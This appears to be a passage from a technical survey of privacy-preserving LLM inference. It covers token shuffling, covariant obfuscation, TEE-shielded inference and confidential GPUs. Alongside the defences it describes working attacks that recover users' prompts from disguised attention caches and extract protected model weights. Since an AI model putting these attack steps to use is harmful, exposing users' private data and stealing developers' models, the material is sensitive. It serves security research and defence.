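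*Hidden No More* proposes a defence, Cascade, that gives each machine the activations of only some of the tokens. The attack needs every earlier token to test the next one. If a machine had the activations of only the first and tenth tokens of a Gemma prompt, its owner would have to guess the eight in between from about 10⁴³ combinations. The paper reports that Cascade withstands this attack and earlier ones while remaining efficient. The classifier by Luo, Yu and Xiao would be a demanding test, because it identifies each token from its own activation without knowing the others. Cascade also relies on the machines' owners not pooling their activations, so a Sybil attack could undermine it.

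### Prompts that make shuffling useless

An attacker who can submit her own text can choose a prompt that shuffling doesn't change. If she repeats one word, the first layer computes the same attention value vector for every position, so shuffling the vectors has no effect.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this in *When Shuffling Fails* to break KV-Cloak, a scheme that disguises stored attention keys and values. KV-Cloak rotates the vectors, adds a marker to one row, shuffles the rows and mixes them with a secret matrix. It chooses a new order for every block of tokens but reuses the other secrets. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders, but when all the tokens are the same, only the marker's position matters, so there are 16 possible results.

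The attacker collects these results and subtracts one from another. The identical rows cancel out, leaving only the effect of the marker, and she can calculate the reused secrets from these differences. She can then undo the disguise on other users' blocks and look up each vector in a table she has made with the public model. This gives her the tokens in each block but not their order.

On 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in the protected blocks when run on a graphics processor. A language model then put the tokens into a plausible order, and on a sample of 602 prompts the reordered text was very close in meaning to the original. The attacker needs access to the stored blocks, and her own prompt must be processed with the same secrets as the victim's. Changing the secrets between requests would prevent her from applying what she learned from one prompt to another. Yi and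 colleagues found the same collapse in the number of distinguishable orders in PermLLM and in Thomas and colleagues' code for shuffling rows.

As a replacement, they propose ordinary authenticated encryption, which protects the blocks only while they are in storage.

### Covariant obfuscation

In March 2026, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, proposed a disguise that combines shuffling, noise and more general matrices. They work at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, and Nanjing University. Let f be the model, x the prompt and θ the weights. Covariant obfuscation changes both x and θ so that

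f̃(φ(x), Φ(θ)) ≈ ψ(f(x, θ)),

where φ disguises the prompt, Φ changes the weights, f̃ is the model running on disguised data and ψ disguises the answer in a way that the user can reverse. They prove that separately disguised parts of a model also work together if their disguises match where they meet, and they give limits on how far the errors can add up.

In AloePri, the user's software creates a secret table that replaces every token in the vocabulary with another. For example, it might replace every "cat" in the user's prompts with "seven". The server receives meaningless text and returns a meaningless answer, which the user's software translates back. For the model to work with the replaced tokens, the software reorders the rows of the embedding table and the columns of the output layer.

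If the software only reordered the rows, a server with the public model could match them to the originals and recover the secret table. The software therefore adds random noise to both sets of weights. At the recommended setting, the noise in the embedding table is as strong as the natural variation in its numbers. The software then multiplies the weights by random key matrices, which cancel out between neighbouring parts of the model. These matrices also lengthen each activation, by 256 numbers at the default setting, and the extra length allows an unlimited choice of keys.

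AloePri uses shuffling and scaling inside the feed-forward layers because the key matrices can't pass through an activation function. In attention, it rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, because the model marks a token's position with rotations of the same kind. It also shuffles the layer's parallel attention heads and small blocks within them. In one test, an attack recovered 87% of tokens from the attention scores without this shuffling and none with it.

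AloePri protects prompts and answers but doesn't keep the model secret from the user, who needs all the weights to disguise them. Each user also needs her own copy on the server. Uploading an 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 15 hours at 100 megabits per second. Lin and colleagues report that the model then runs at about its normal speed in standard serving software.

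### What the tests and the proof show

Lin and colleagues tested seven attacks. Two compare the disguised weights with the public ones, three use activations or embeddings, and two use token frequencies. The most successful attack sorts the numbers in the weights and looks for matches, much as Thomas and colleagues did with activations. The table gives this attack's results on prompts containing personal information, along with each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

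| Model | MMLU, undisguised | MMLU, disguised | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 65.9 | 63.5 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 91.7 | 90.7 | 5% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 84.8 | 84.5 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 83.5 | 83.6 | 10% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 78.9 | 79.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.6 | 86.2 | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.6 | 84.6 | 25% |

The attack recovered less than 3% of the personal details in any model. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but it dropped 7 points for Qwen3-MoE on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Methods that alter only the text did much worse. On Qwen2.5-14B, RANTEXT left 57% of tokens readable and reduced the MMLU score from 82 to 38.

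Because the table never changes, a server can count how often each token appears across many prompts. Lin and colleagues gave an attacker medical text from the same collection as the victim's. For 16.5% of tokens, the correct token was among the attacker's 100 best guesses based on frequency. When the attacker had general text instead, the share fell to 1%.

An attacker who knew part of a prompt could do much better, but none of the seven attacks covers this case. Many coding agents begin every request with long instructions that anyone can read online. If the server's owner lined up these instructions with the disguised version, she would learn the replacement for every token in them, including most common words. She could recognise the instructions without knowing which agent the user had, because tokens would repeat in the same positions. The user could stop this only by making a new table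 and uploading the whole model again.

Lin and colleagues also prove a privacy guarantee, using a version of differential privacy based on how many swaps of vocabulary entries turn one text into another. The user can add an optional step that randomly replaces some tokens before translation. If ε₁ is the guarantee of that step alone and n is the size of the vocabulary, the combined guarantee is

ε = ε₁ − ε₁² / (4(n − 1)ε₂),

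for ε₁ up to 2(n − 1)ε₂, and (n − 1)ε₂ above that. The value of ε₂ depends on how large the weights are compared with the noise. Because ε is always smaller than ε₁, they conclude that disguising the weights adds privacy.

The improvement is too small to matter. A matrix's squared singular values add up to the same total as its squared entries, so at the recommended noise level ε₂ is at least π²n. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, (n − 1)ε₂ is then more than 200 billion. If the user skips the optional step, that is the entire guarantee, and it sets no useful limit on what the server can learn. If she includes the step with ε₁ = 8, disguising the weights lowers ε by less than one ten-billionth.

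AloePri's security therefore depends on the failure of known attacks. Lin and colleagues say they designed it against attackers with limited abilities and don't claim protection in the worst case. Secret sharing, by contrast, comes with a proof that no method, known or unknown, can recover the secret from a single share. The proof assumes only that the share is properly random and that its holder doesn't obtain the other one.

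Good results against known attacks can be misleading. In Luo, Chen and colleagues' tests on Centaur, none of three inversion attacks scored above 13 out of 100 on shuffled activations, and most did about as well as on random data. Those attacks didn't sort the numbers. The following year, Thomas and colleagues published an attack that did. Nobody appears to have published a successful attack on AloePri by October 2026, seven months after its release.

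## Running the sensitive parts of a model in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a program work on readable text and weights while the processor hides them from the machine's owner. This avoids the need to compute on encrypted or disguised data, but TEEs are too small or too slow to run a large model well. Designers therefore keep the sensitive parts of a model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. Anything private sent to that processor must be disguised, and researchers have broken several of these disguises.

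### How a TEE keeps the owner out

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read any program's memory, and the owner controls the operating system. A processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) checks every request for the protected memory and refuses any from outside the TEE, including those from the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

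Main memory sits on separate chips, where someone with physical access could try to read it. These processors therefore encrypt protected data before writing it to memory, using a key that stays inside the processor. This makes a physical attack harder but doesn't rule one out.

A remote user also needs evidence that a TEE is real and not a program imitating one, which attestation provides. Suppose a hospital wants to send letters to a TEE on a stranger's machine. The processor computes a hash of the TEE program's code as it loads it, and the program then creates a new pair of keys. The hospital sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number, the hash and the program's public key. The hospital checks the signature against a certificate from the processor's manufacturer. The random number shows that the report is new, and the hash shows which program is running.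 If the hospital has inspected that program and trusts it, the hospital encrypts the letters with the public key, and only the program in the TEE can decrypt them.

Attestation would suit an open network such as Petals because each machine could prove that it runs an approved program that deletes activations after use. An attacker posing as many participants would then be unable to read the data on her own machines. But attestation doesn't show that the approved program is free of faults, and it is worthless if someone extracts the processor's signing key.

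The main drawback is capacity. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, compare the protected memory of common TEEs:

| TEE | What it protects | Protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, version 1 | One program | About 128 MB |
| Intel SGX, version 2 | One program | About 128 MB on personal computers, gigabytes on servers |
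| Arm TrustZone | A separate part of the system | 16 to 64 MB |
| AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Gigabytes |

The larger TEEs can hold a language model, but they run it on CPUs, which multiply matrices much more slowly than GPUs.

### Borrowing a graphics processor

Slalom, a system that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, showed how a TEE can use an untrusted graphics processor without revealing activations to it. The TEE adds a random mask r to an activation E and sends the sum. The graphics processor multiplies the sum by the weight matrix W, and the TEE subtracts the mask's effect:

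EW = (E + r)W − rW.

Suppose E is (2, 3), the mask r is (10, −4), and the layer has one output with weights 1 and 2. The graphics processor receives (12, −1) and returns 12 − 2 = 10. The TEE subtracts the mask's effect, 10 − 8 = 2, and gets 8, the same result as applying the layer directly to E (2 + 6). This works only for linear steps, so the TEE has to compute softmax, normalisation and activation functions itself.

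The TEE must use each mask only once. If it reuses the mask for the next activation, (5, 3), the graphics processor receives (15, −1). The processor's owner can subtract the previous message from this one and get (3, 0), the difference between the two activations. If she knows one of the activations, perhaps because it came from her own prompt, she can calculate the mask and read every other activation it was used on.

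Computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing EW, so a TEE that computes the correction for a fresh mask on the spot saves no multiplications over running the layer itself. Slalom computes pairs of r and rW beforehand, which shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't reduce the total work. Saini and colleagues measured this work for one large matrix in each layer of Llama-3-8B. With fresh masks computed on the spot, the first token after a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds when the TEE built its masks from a small stored set. At that rate, a TEE could prepare fresh masks for about 60,000 tokens in a day and would have to store 2.4 megabytes per token. Their program used a single processor thread, so one that used more threads could prepare more.

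To work as a true one-time pad, the masks must make every masked value equally likely. This is possible with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as in secure aggregation, but not with floating-point numbers, which don't wrap around. If the masks lie between −10 and 10 and the graphics processor receives 12, its owner learns that the activation was at least 2. Larger masks hide more but reduce precision. Near 1,000, a 16-bit floating-point number can only be a multiple of 0.5, so adding 0.1234 to a mask of 1,000 gives 1,000, and the TEE gets back zero. With a mask of 10, it gets back 0.125. The usual remedy is to convert activations and weights to whole numbers and calculate modulo a large prime.

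Slalom also checks the graphics processor's results with Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the layer in the example has a second output with weights 3 and 1, so the correct result for the input (12, −1) is (10, 35). The TEE has chosen a secret vector in advance, say (2, 5), and multiplied the weight matrix by it to get (17, 9). It now compares the result times the secret vector, 10 × 2 + 35 × 5 = 195, with the input times (17, 9), 12 × 17 − 1 × 9 = 195. If the graphics processor had returned (11, 35), the first sum would be 197 and the TEE would detect the error.

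### Two ways to train with TEEs

Huang and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, applied masking to the joint training of language models. Nguyen and colleagues cited this scheme as a response to the unresolved problem. The scheme has two versions.

Method 1 is for clients with small, cheap TEEs. Each client's graphics processor runs the base model's linear layers, while the client's TEE holds the adapter and computes the non-linear steps. The adapter is either a LoRA or the trained embeddings of P-Tuning v2, a method related to soft prompts. The TEE masks every activation before sending it to the graphics processor. After a round of training, the client's TEE encrypts its update and sends it to a TEE on the server, which decrypts and averages the clients' updates.

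Neither the server's owner nor the clients can read the adapter if the TEEs and masks remain secure. Secure aggregation protects the adapter less, since it gives every hospital the finished version in readable form. Method 1 doesn't hide the base model, because the graphics processors need its weights.

Attention requires a more complicated correction because both factors are private. The TEE masks the queries Q and the keys K, the graphics processor multiplies them, and the TEE recovers

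QK = (Q + r_Q)(K + r_K) − (Q + r_Q)r_K − r_Q(K + r_K) + r_Q r_K.

With Q = 3, K = 5 and masks of 4 and −2, the graphics processor returns 7 × 3 = 21. The TEE then recovers QK by computing 21 + 14 − 12 − 8 = 15. It can prepare the −8, which is r_Q r_K, in advance, but the 14 and −12 depend on the current activations. When Q and K are matrices, each of these two terms is a matrix product as large as QK. If the TEE computes both, it does twice the work of multiplying Q and K itself. Huang and colleagues don't describe any structure in the masks that would reduce the work.

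They also leave out details that affect security, such as how the TEE obtains rW for the linear layers and whether it ever reuses a mask. Their formulas cover only the forward pass, although the error signals in the backward pass go through the same linear layers and would need masks too. Unlike Slalom, the scheme doesn't check the graphics processor's results.

Method 2 avoids most of this traffic by dividing the model between layers. Each client runs the first part, whose weights never change, on all its training text. It encrypts the resulting activations and uploads them once to a large TEE on the server, which trains the remaining layers. The clients need no TEEs, and the server sends no gradients back to them. The model in the tests has activations of 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, so a million tokens would produce about 8 gigabytes, which would take 11 minutes to upload at 100 megabits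 per second.

The server's TEE ranks the parallel heads in its layers' attention matrices by the total size of their weights and trains only the largest, on the assumption that these matter most. It adds LoRA to the feed-forward part. Clients never receive the trained layers and have to send their questions to the server after training.

### What the tests measured

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on ChatGLM-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, using five Chinese medical datasets. They divided each dataset equally among three clients and trained for ten rounds. In Method 2, the TEE held the last four layers. The table shows the average accuracy over the five datasets and the time per item.

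| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Training time | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, with LoRA | 69.5% | 0.48 s | 0.11 s |
| Method 1, with LoRA | 69.0% | 17.06 s | 2.43 s |
| Method 2 | 71.7% | 4.33 s | 0.73 s |
| Whole model in TEEs, with LoRA | 69.5% | 17.92 s | 3.14 s |

With LoRA, Method 1 trained only 5% faster than a model that ran entirely in TEEs, so using the graphics processor saved little time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the masked arithmetic and the transfers between the TEE and the graphics processor. The speedup was larger with P-Tuning v2, where Method 1 took 11.76 seconds and the TEE-only model took 17.60. They attribute Method 1's small loss of accuracy to rounding errors from masking 16-bit numbers.

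Method 2 was about nine times slower than unprotected training. It trained 85 million parameters while the LoRA arrangements trained 15 million, so its higher accuracy isn't a benefit of the security measures. A fair comparison would require training the same 85 million parameters without protection. Keeping eight layers in the TEE and training all their attention weights raised the average accuracy to 75.4%, but required training 540 million parameters.

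The tests measured accuracy and speed but included no attacks. Huang and colleagues assume that nobody can read data inside a TEE. Method 2 depends entirely on this assumption, because the clients' activations come from the unchanged layers of a public model. Attackers who know a model's weights have recovered text from such activations, even from the output of the last layer. Method 1 depends on both the assumption and its masks, which cannot provide perfect secrecy because they use a 16-bit floating-point format.

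### Masks from a small stored set

To avoid computing the correction for each new mask from scratch, a TEE can store a few secret vectors along with their effects. It makes each mask by adding the vectors in random proportions, and gets the correction by adding their stored effects in the same proportions. Saini and colleagues found that, for one large matrix in a layer of Llama-3-8B, storing ten vectors reduced the correction time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 and the memory from 224 megabytes to 0.7.

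This shortcut effectively reuses masks. Each mask looks new, but they all lie in the same ten dimensions out of thousands, so an attacker who collects enough masks can calculate those dimensions and filter them out.

Saini and colleagues tried this on a version of TransLinkGuard, a 2024 system that protects private weights on a customer's device. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights, and the TEE has to put the activations in the matching order. It masks them first to hide the order from the graphics processor's owner. Suppose there is only one stored vector, which reaches her as (1, 2, 3) after shuffling. She gives the TEE an activation of zeros and gets back only the mask, such as (2, 4, 6), which reveals the 1:2:3 pattern. She then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (3, 7, 9). Only subtracting 1 from the middle number restores the pattern, so the TEE must have moved the first number to the second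 position. She repeats this for every position.

For Llama-3-8B with ten stored vectors, the attack needed 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers. The copied model had the same accuracy as the original on a mathematics test. It also produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the TEE.

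Using a random subset of the stored vectors for each mask only increased the number of queries the attack needed. Storing more vectors slowed the attack in proportion, but a 128-megabyte TEE can hold at most 56 vectors per layer of Llama-3-8B.

The researchers attacked their own simulation, not a deployed product. They argue that TransLinkGuard would have to take the shortcut to run large models at a useful speed. The attacker must also be able to choose the activations sent to the TEE. This is easy if the TEE accepts whatever the graphics processor sends, but harder if it checks earlier results.

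The shortcut would be just as dangerous for prompts. If a TEE masked activations of 4,096 numbers with combinations of the same ten vectors, an attacker who had found the ten dimensions those vectors span could read the activations' components in the other 4,086. If the model were public, the attacker could then compare those components with the activations of candidate tokens.

Stored combinations can also undermine checks on the graphics processor. Soter and TSQP, two other systems for protecting models on devices, mix test inputs with the real activations and compare the results with correct answers held in the TEE. Soter builds its tests from ten fixed inputs. An attacker can record two sets of messages from unrelated requests and calculate which dimensions they share. Only the tests have dimensions in common, so she can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.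 In simulations, Saini and colleagues identified the tests every time once they had recorded enough messages. Slalom's check avoids this problem because its secret vector never leaves the TEE.

### Leaving some layers outside

Slalom hides activations from the graphics processor but not weights. Later systems were meant to protect the weights of a private model too, usually one that a company had fine-tuned from a public model and installed on customers' devices. A distributed network would face the same problem if it put a shard of a private model on a stranger's machine.

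The simplest approach, which DarkneTZ took in 2020, is to run some layers in the TEE and leave the others readable outside it. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), Ziqi Zhang and colleagues showed why this protects little. An attacker can copy the exposed layers, fill the gaps with layers from the public model and briefly train the combined model on a little data. Fine-tuning changes most layers only slightly, so the substitute layers are already close to the hidden ones.

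Their replacement, TEESlice, divides the model before training it. The developer keeps the public model's weights fixed, attaches small private pieces to them and trains only those pieces, which then run in the TEE. Everything outside the TEE is already public, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it. Method 1 applies the same principle by putting the adapter in a TEE and leaving the base model outside. This works only if the company is willing to build on a public model and change it in small private pieces, because a fully private model has no public part to leave outside.

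### Disguising weights for the graphics processor

A TEE can also disguise private weights before giving them to the graphics processor. The safest disguise would add a random number to every weight, but removing its effect would take as much computation as the original multiplication. Designers therefore choose disguises with a simple structure. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight disguises of seven published systems to four operations, and six of the systems use only one of them.

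| Operation | Examples | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a few weights | NNSplitter | Almost all the weights |
| Reordering the columns of a matrix | TransLinkGuard | The contents of each column |
| Multiplying weights by secret factors | Soter, TSQP | The direction of each column |
| Adding a mask built from a few vectors | LoRO | The part of each column outside the mask's dimensions |

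Reordering and rescaling a private model's columns fails to hide them if the attacker has the public model it was fine-tuned from. Suppose a column of the public model is (3, 4), and fine-tuning has changed it to (3.1, 4). If the TEE doubles the column and moves it elsewhere, the attacker sees (6.2, 8), which still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4). *Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this similarity to show that five widely used defences were vulnerable, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The attack, ArrowMatch, matches columns by direction and then adjusts their lengths using answers from the protected model.

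Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak. It changes the direction of each column by adding a different multiple of one secret vector v, so that a column w becomes pw + qv, where p and q are secret numbers. It then reorders the columns. To correct the graphics processor's result, the TEE only has to multiply the activations by v, which takes little computation. ArrowMatch did little better against this defence than an attacker with no access to the weights.

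A year later, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak by removing the shared vector. Suppose the private column is (3.1, 4, 1) and v affects only the third number. After doubling and masking, the column might be (6.2, 8, 52), which points in a different direction from the public column (3, 4, 1). But if the attacker ignores the third number, the remaining pairs, (6.2, 8) and (3, 4), point in nearly the same direction. In a real model, v can point in any direction, but its multiples add so much variation that a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds it. A column in BERT-base has at least 768 numbers, so the attacker loses very little information by ignoring one direction.

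The attack, ArrowRevelio, needs only the public model and one copy of the disguised weights. In six tests on language and image models, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The copied classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5% of test inputs.

ArrowCloak's designers had also offered a mathematical argument for its security. They rewrote the task of recovering the weights so that it resembled learning with errors, a problem of solving equations with small random errors, which cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues point out that this resemblance doesn't prove ArrowCloak is secure, because an easy problem can resemble a hard one. A valid proof would show that anyone able to break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. The numbers in ArrowCloak's equations also lack the random distribution that learning with errors requires.

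Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but removes the reason for using a graphics processor. With 64 vectors, the attacker's copy of a BERT-base model that judges whether film reviews are positive agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512 vectors, agreement fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing between two answers. But for a 768-by-768 matrix, correcting for 512 vectors takes a third more multiplications than the original product.

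### Why changing the disguise can help the attacker

Many of these systems periodically choose new secret factors, orders and masks so that an attacker can't study one disguised version of the weights for long. But the underlying weights stay the same, and Zhou and colleagues show that an attacker can learn from comparing several versions. Their attack, Collapse, works against all four operations combined.

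The attacker first has to match the columns of two versions. Suppose each version's mask is built from two vectors. She takes 32 columns from each version and counts how many of the 64 are linearly independent. If both sets contain the same original columns, the count is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36, because corresponding columns differ only in length and in their masks. If five of the columns don't correspond, the count is 41. By swapping columns and recounting, she can put both versions in the same order. Four versions in the same order give her enough equations to calculate the masks and subtract them. She then uses the public model to find the original order of the columns and estimate their lengths. Finally, she trains the result on at most 1% as much data as the company used.

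Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse on the weight disguises of five published systems, using three language models and an image model. The copied models averaged 90.3 to 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the actual private weights and 62.5% for the public model fine-tuned on the same small amount of data. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and all the tasks were classification, so the experiments didn't test how well a stolen model would write.

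Both attacks rely on a known public model to put the columns back in order, so a model that a network had trained from scratch would not have this weakness. But the attack on stored masks doesn't need a public model, so a system with that flaw could still expose a model trained from scratch.

As a replacement, Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns together instead of only moving them, so that each exposed column combines two original ones. They also propose mixing rows. Against Collapse, which they didn't adapt to the new method, this reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, no better than fine-tuning the public model. They don't claim the method is secure in general. Mixing columns alone would probably not be enough, because 768 columns form fewer than 300,000 pairs, and an attacker with the public model could test them all. Nobody has yet shown whether mixing the rows prevents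 this.

The new disguise is about as slow as ArrowCloak. In a prototype, one layer of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise, and the graphics processor worked for only about 5 of them. The TEE spent the rest preparing data, exchanging it with the graphics processor and correcting the results. Zhou and colleagues excluded Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell processors from their study because those can be part of the protected area.

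## Confidential GPUs and the attacks on them

Nvidia's Hopper processors and their Blackwell successors can become part of a trusted execution environment (TEE). A whole language model can then run on fast hardware in readable form inside the TEE, hidden from the machine's owner, without masks or disguised weights. This usually slows the model by a few per cent, though unsuitable software can raise this to almost 40%. But in 2025 researchers showed that anyone who can open a server, as every server's owner in a network like Petals can, is able to defeat the protection of current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars.

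### How a GPU joins a protected virtual machine

A graphics processor (GPU) can keep data confidential only when used with a protected virtual machine on a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The program, the prompts and the weights arrive in the virtual machine first, and the virtual machine controls the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore also access whatever is on the GPU.

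Nvidia has published only outlines of how the two are connected. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) filled in much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100, a Hopper GPU for data centres, and comparing what they found with Nvidia's patents. Some details remain unclear. For example, a talk at an Nvidia conference and the patents differ on which part of the chip handles attestation.

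During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU. When the server starts, the GPU checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then sets up a shared secret with the GPU, and both derive separate keys from it for commands and data. These keys protect the traffic on PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, which the server's owner could otherwise tap. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and copies it to ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches it from there.

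Gu and colleagues point out that code and data have to be readable in the GPU's memory while the GPU computes, although Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the data as encrypted there too. The GPU's memory is in the same package as the processor, and an attacker who tried to probe it would probably destroy the chip. The CPU's separate memory modules are easier to reach.

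A remote user needs evidence that both the CPU and the GPU are running approved hardware and software before she sends anything secret. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one with a key derived from its burned-in secret. Nvidia runs a service that compares both reports with reference values. If they match, the user can send her prompt, or the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights. This check normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

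### From one GPU to several servers

A large model needs more than one GPU, but when Gu and colleagues ran their tests, their server could protect only one H100 at a time. According to Nvidia, a protected virtual machine can use up to eight Blackwell GPUs, which also encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, a fast direct connection. Each GPU has its own burned-in key and its own encrypted session with the virtual machine.

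Beyond one server, protection depends on the application. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for running private models on other people's hardware. The design does not protect network connections between applications, so applications have to set up their own secure channels.

Suppose server A holds the first half of a model and server B the second. Before A sends any activations, its program should request and check B's attestation reports, and B's program should do the same with A's. Each program must also check that the encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine that the report describes. Otherwise, an attacker could pass on B's genuine report but receive the activations herself.

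| Connection | What encrypts the data | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to main memory | The CPU | A remote user checks the CPU's report |
| CPU to GPU | Nvidia's driver and the GPU | A remote user, or a service acting for her, checks both reports |
| GPU to GPU in one server | The GPUs, over NVLink | The same user or service checks a report from every GPU |
| Server to server | The application | Each server checks the other, if the application includes this step |

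Data centres often use network cards that read a GPU's memory directly, a method called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks it, so data have to pass through the CPU at both ends. They didn't measure the resulting delay.

The delay should hardly matter for a network like Petals. By their figures for small transfers, moving a 24 KiB activation vector between GPU and CPU takes about 35 microseconds, while a message between distant servers can take tens of milliseconds. The delay is a bigger problem for data centres that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another. An encrypted PCIe connection carries about 10 gigabytes per second, so the attention keys and values for 2,048 tokens in a model of GPT-3's size would take about a second to cross it each time, unless the system divided them among several GPUs.

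Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and Nvidia's own CPUs. Nvidia says the system encrypts traffic between CPUs, between GPUs, and between the two. It also supports TDISP, a standard for bringing devices such as network cards into the protected area, which could make the detour through the CPU unnecessary. Nvidia's attestation service checks the network cards along with the processors and software. Nvidia describes the speed as "near-native" but gives no measurements with this description.

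Nvidia's DOCA software offers network encryption between racks at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Encryption alone doesn't extend the TEE from one rack to the next, because a data centre operator who can get the keys can read the traffic. The keys therefore have to stay inside areas that the user has checked by attestation.

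### What the protection costs in speed

Nvidia advertises inference in confidential mode at up to 98% of normal performance. Its published results come from a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs running Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. In 14 tests, confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%, averaging just under 4%. Nvidia says it also measured the time to the first token, but the results table doesn't include it.

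Asad and Grunseid measured similar losses on up to eight B200s, another Blackwell GPU. They work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, so they too have an interest in low figures, but they also report some much higher losses. They ran each comparison on the same server with the protection on and off. With MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, the loss for answers of 2,048 tokens was 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. For answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt and much less for each token afterwards.

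Software can affect the slowdown more than hardware does. Encrypting the command for each new task the CPU sends to the GPU adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 tasks in each step of generation, and the encryption increased the time per step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Recording the tasks once and replaying them with a single command avoids most of this delay. SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU continues working. In confidential mode, the standard version had to wait for each copy and lost 34 to 39% of its throughput. After Asad and Grunseid applied Nvidia's changes to SGLang, the typical loss on one GPU was about 1%.

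Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss on a rented H100 in Google's cloud. They work for Mozilla, which doesn't make the hardware. They calculated their percentages relative to the slower, protected system, which makes the loss look larger. Relative to normal speed, throughput for Mistral-7B fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second. The first token took 22% longer for this model and 28% longer for a larger one.

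A service that keeps switching between models loses more throughput because it has to send weights through the encrypted connection at each switch. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this on one H100 and found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection. The table converts all the results to a share of normal throughput.

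| Source | Hardware | Task | Share of normal throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell Ultra server | Inference, 397 billion parameters | 92.5 to 99% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Inference, long answers | 98.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Inference, long answers | About 97% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Inference, short answers | 86% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, standard SGLang | 61 to 66% |
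| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | 88 to 90% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference, two models | 83 to 85% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Inference with model switching | 59 to 69% |

Even the slowest of these arrangements keeps more than half its normal speed, whereas computing on encrypted data makes a model hundreds of times slower. The results also suggest that Petals' way of dividing a model would suit confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid say that splitting a model into consecutive layers causes almost no slowdown in confidential mode, because the GPUs exchange little data. However, none of the configurations they list uses this method.

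### Services that use attestation

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple described in 2024, handles requests that need a larger model than the user's Apple device can run. Its servers use Apple's own processors instead of Nvidia GPUs. Apple publishes the software that the servers run and records its hashes in a public log that nobody can secretly alter. A user's device encrypts each request for servers that can prove they run software from this log. The software deletes the request after answering and gives Apple's staff no way to log in and look at it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

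Apple also guards the hardware. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre. Apple can do this because it controls the servers from the factory onwards.

Other companies use attestation to protect weights from their own customers. In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a developer licenses a private model to a customer who wants to run it on her own infrastructure. The developer sends her the encrypted weights and gives the key to a key broker, a program that runs in its own protected virtual machine. When the customer starts the model, the broker checks the attestation and sends the key to the virtual machine that will run the model.

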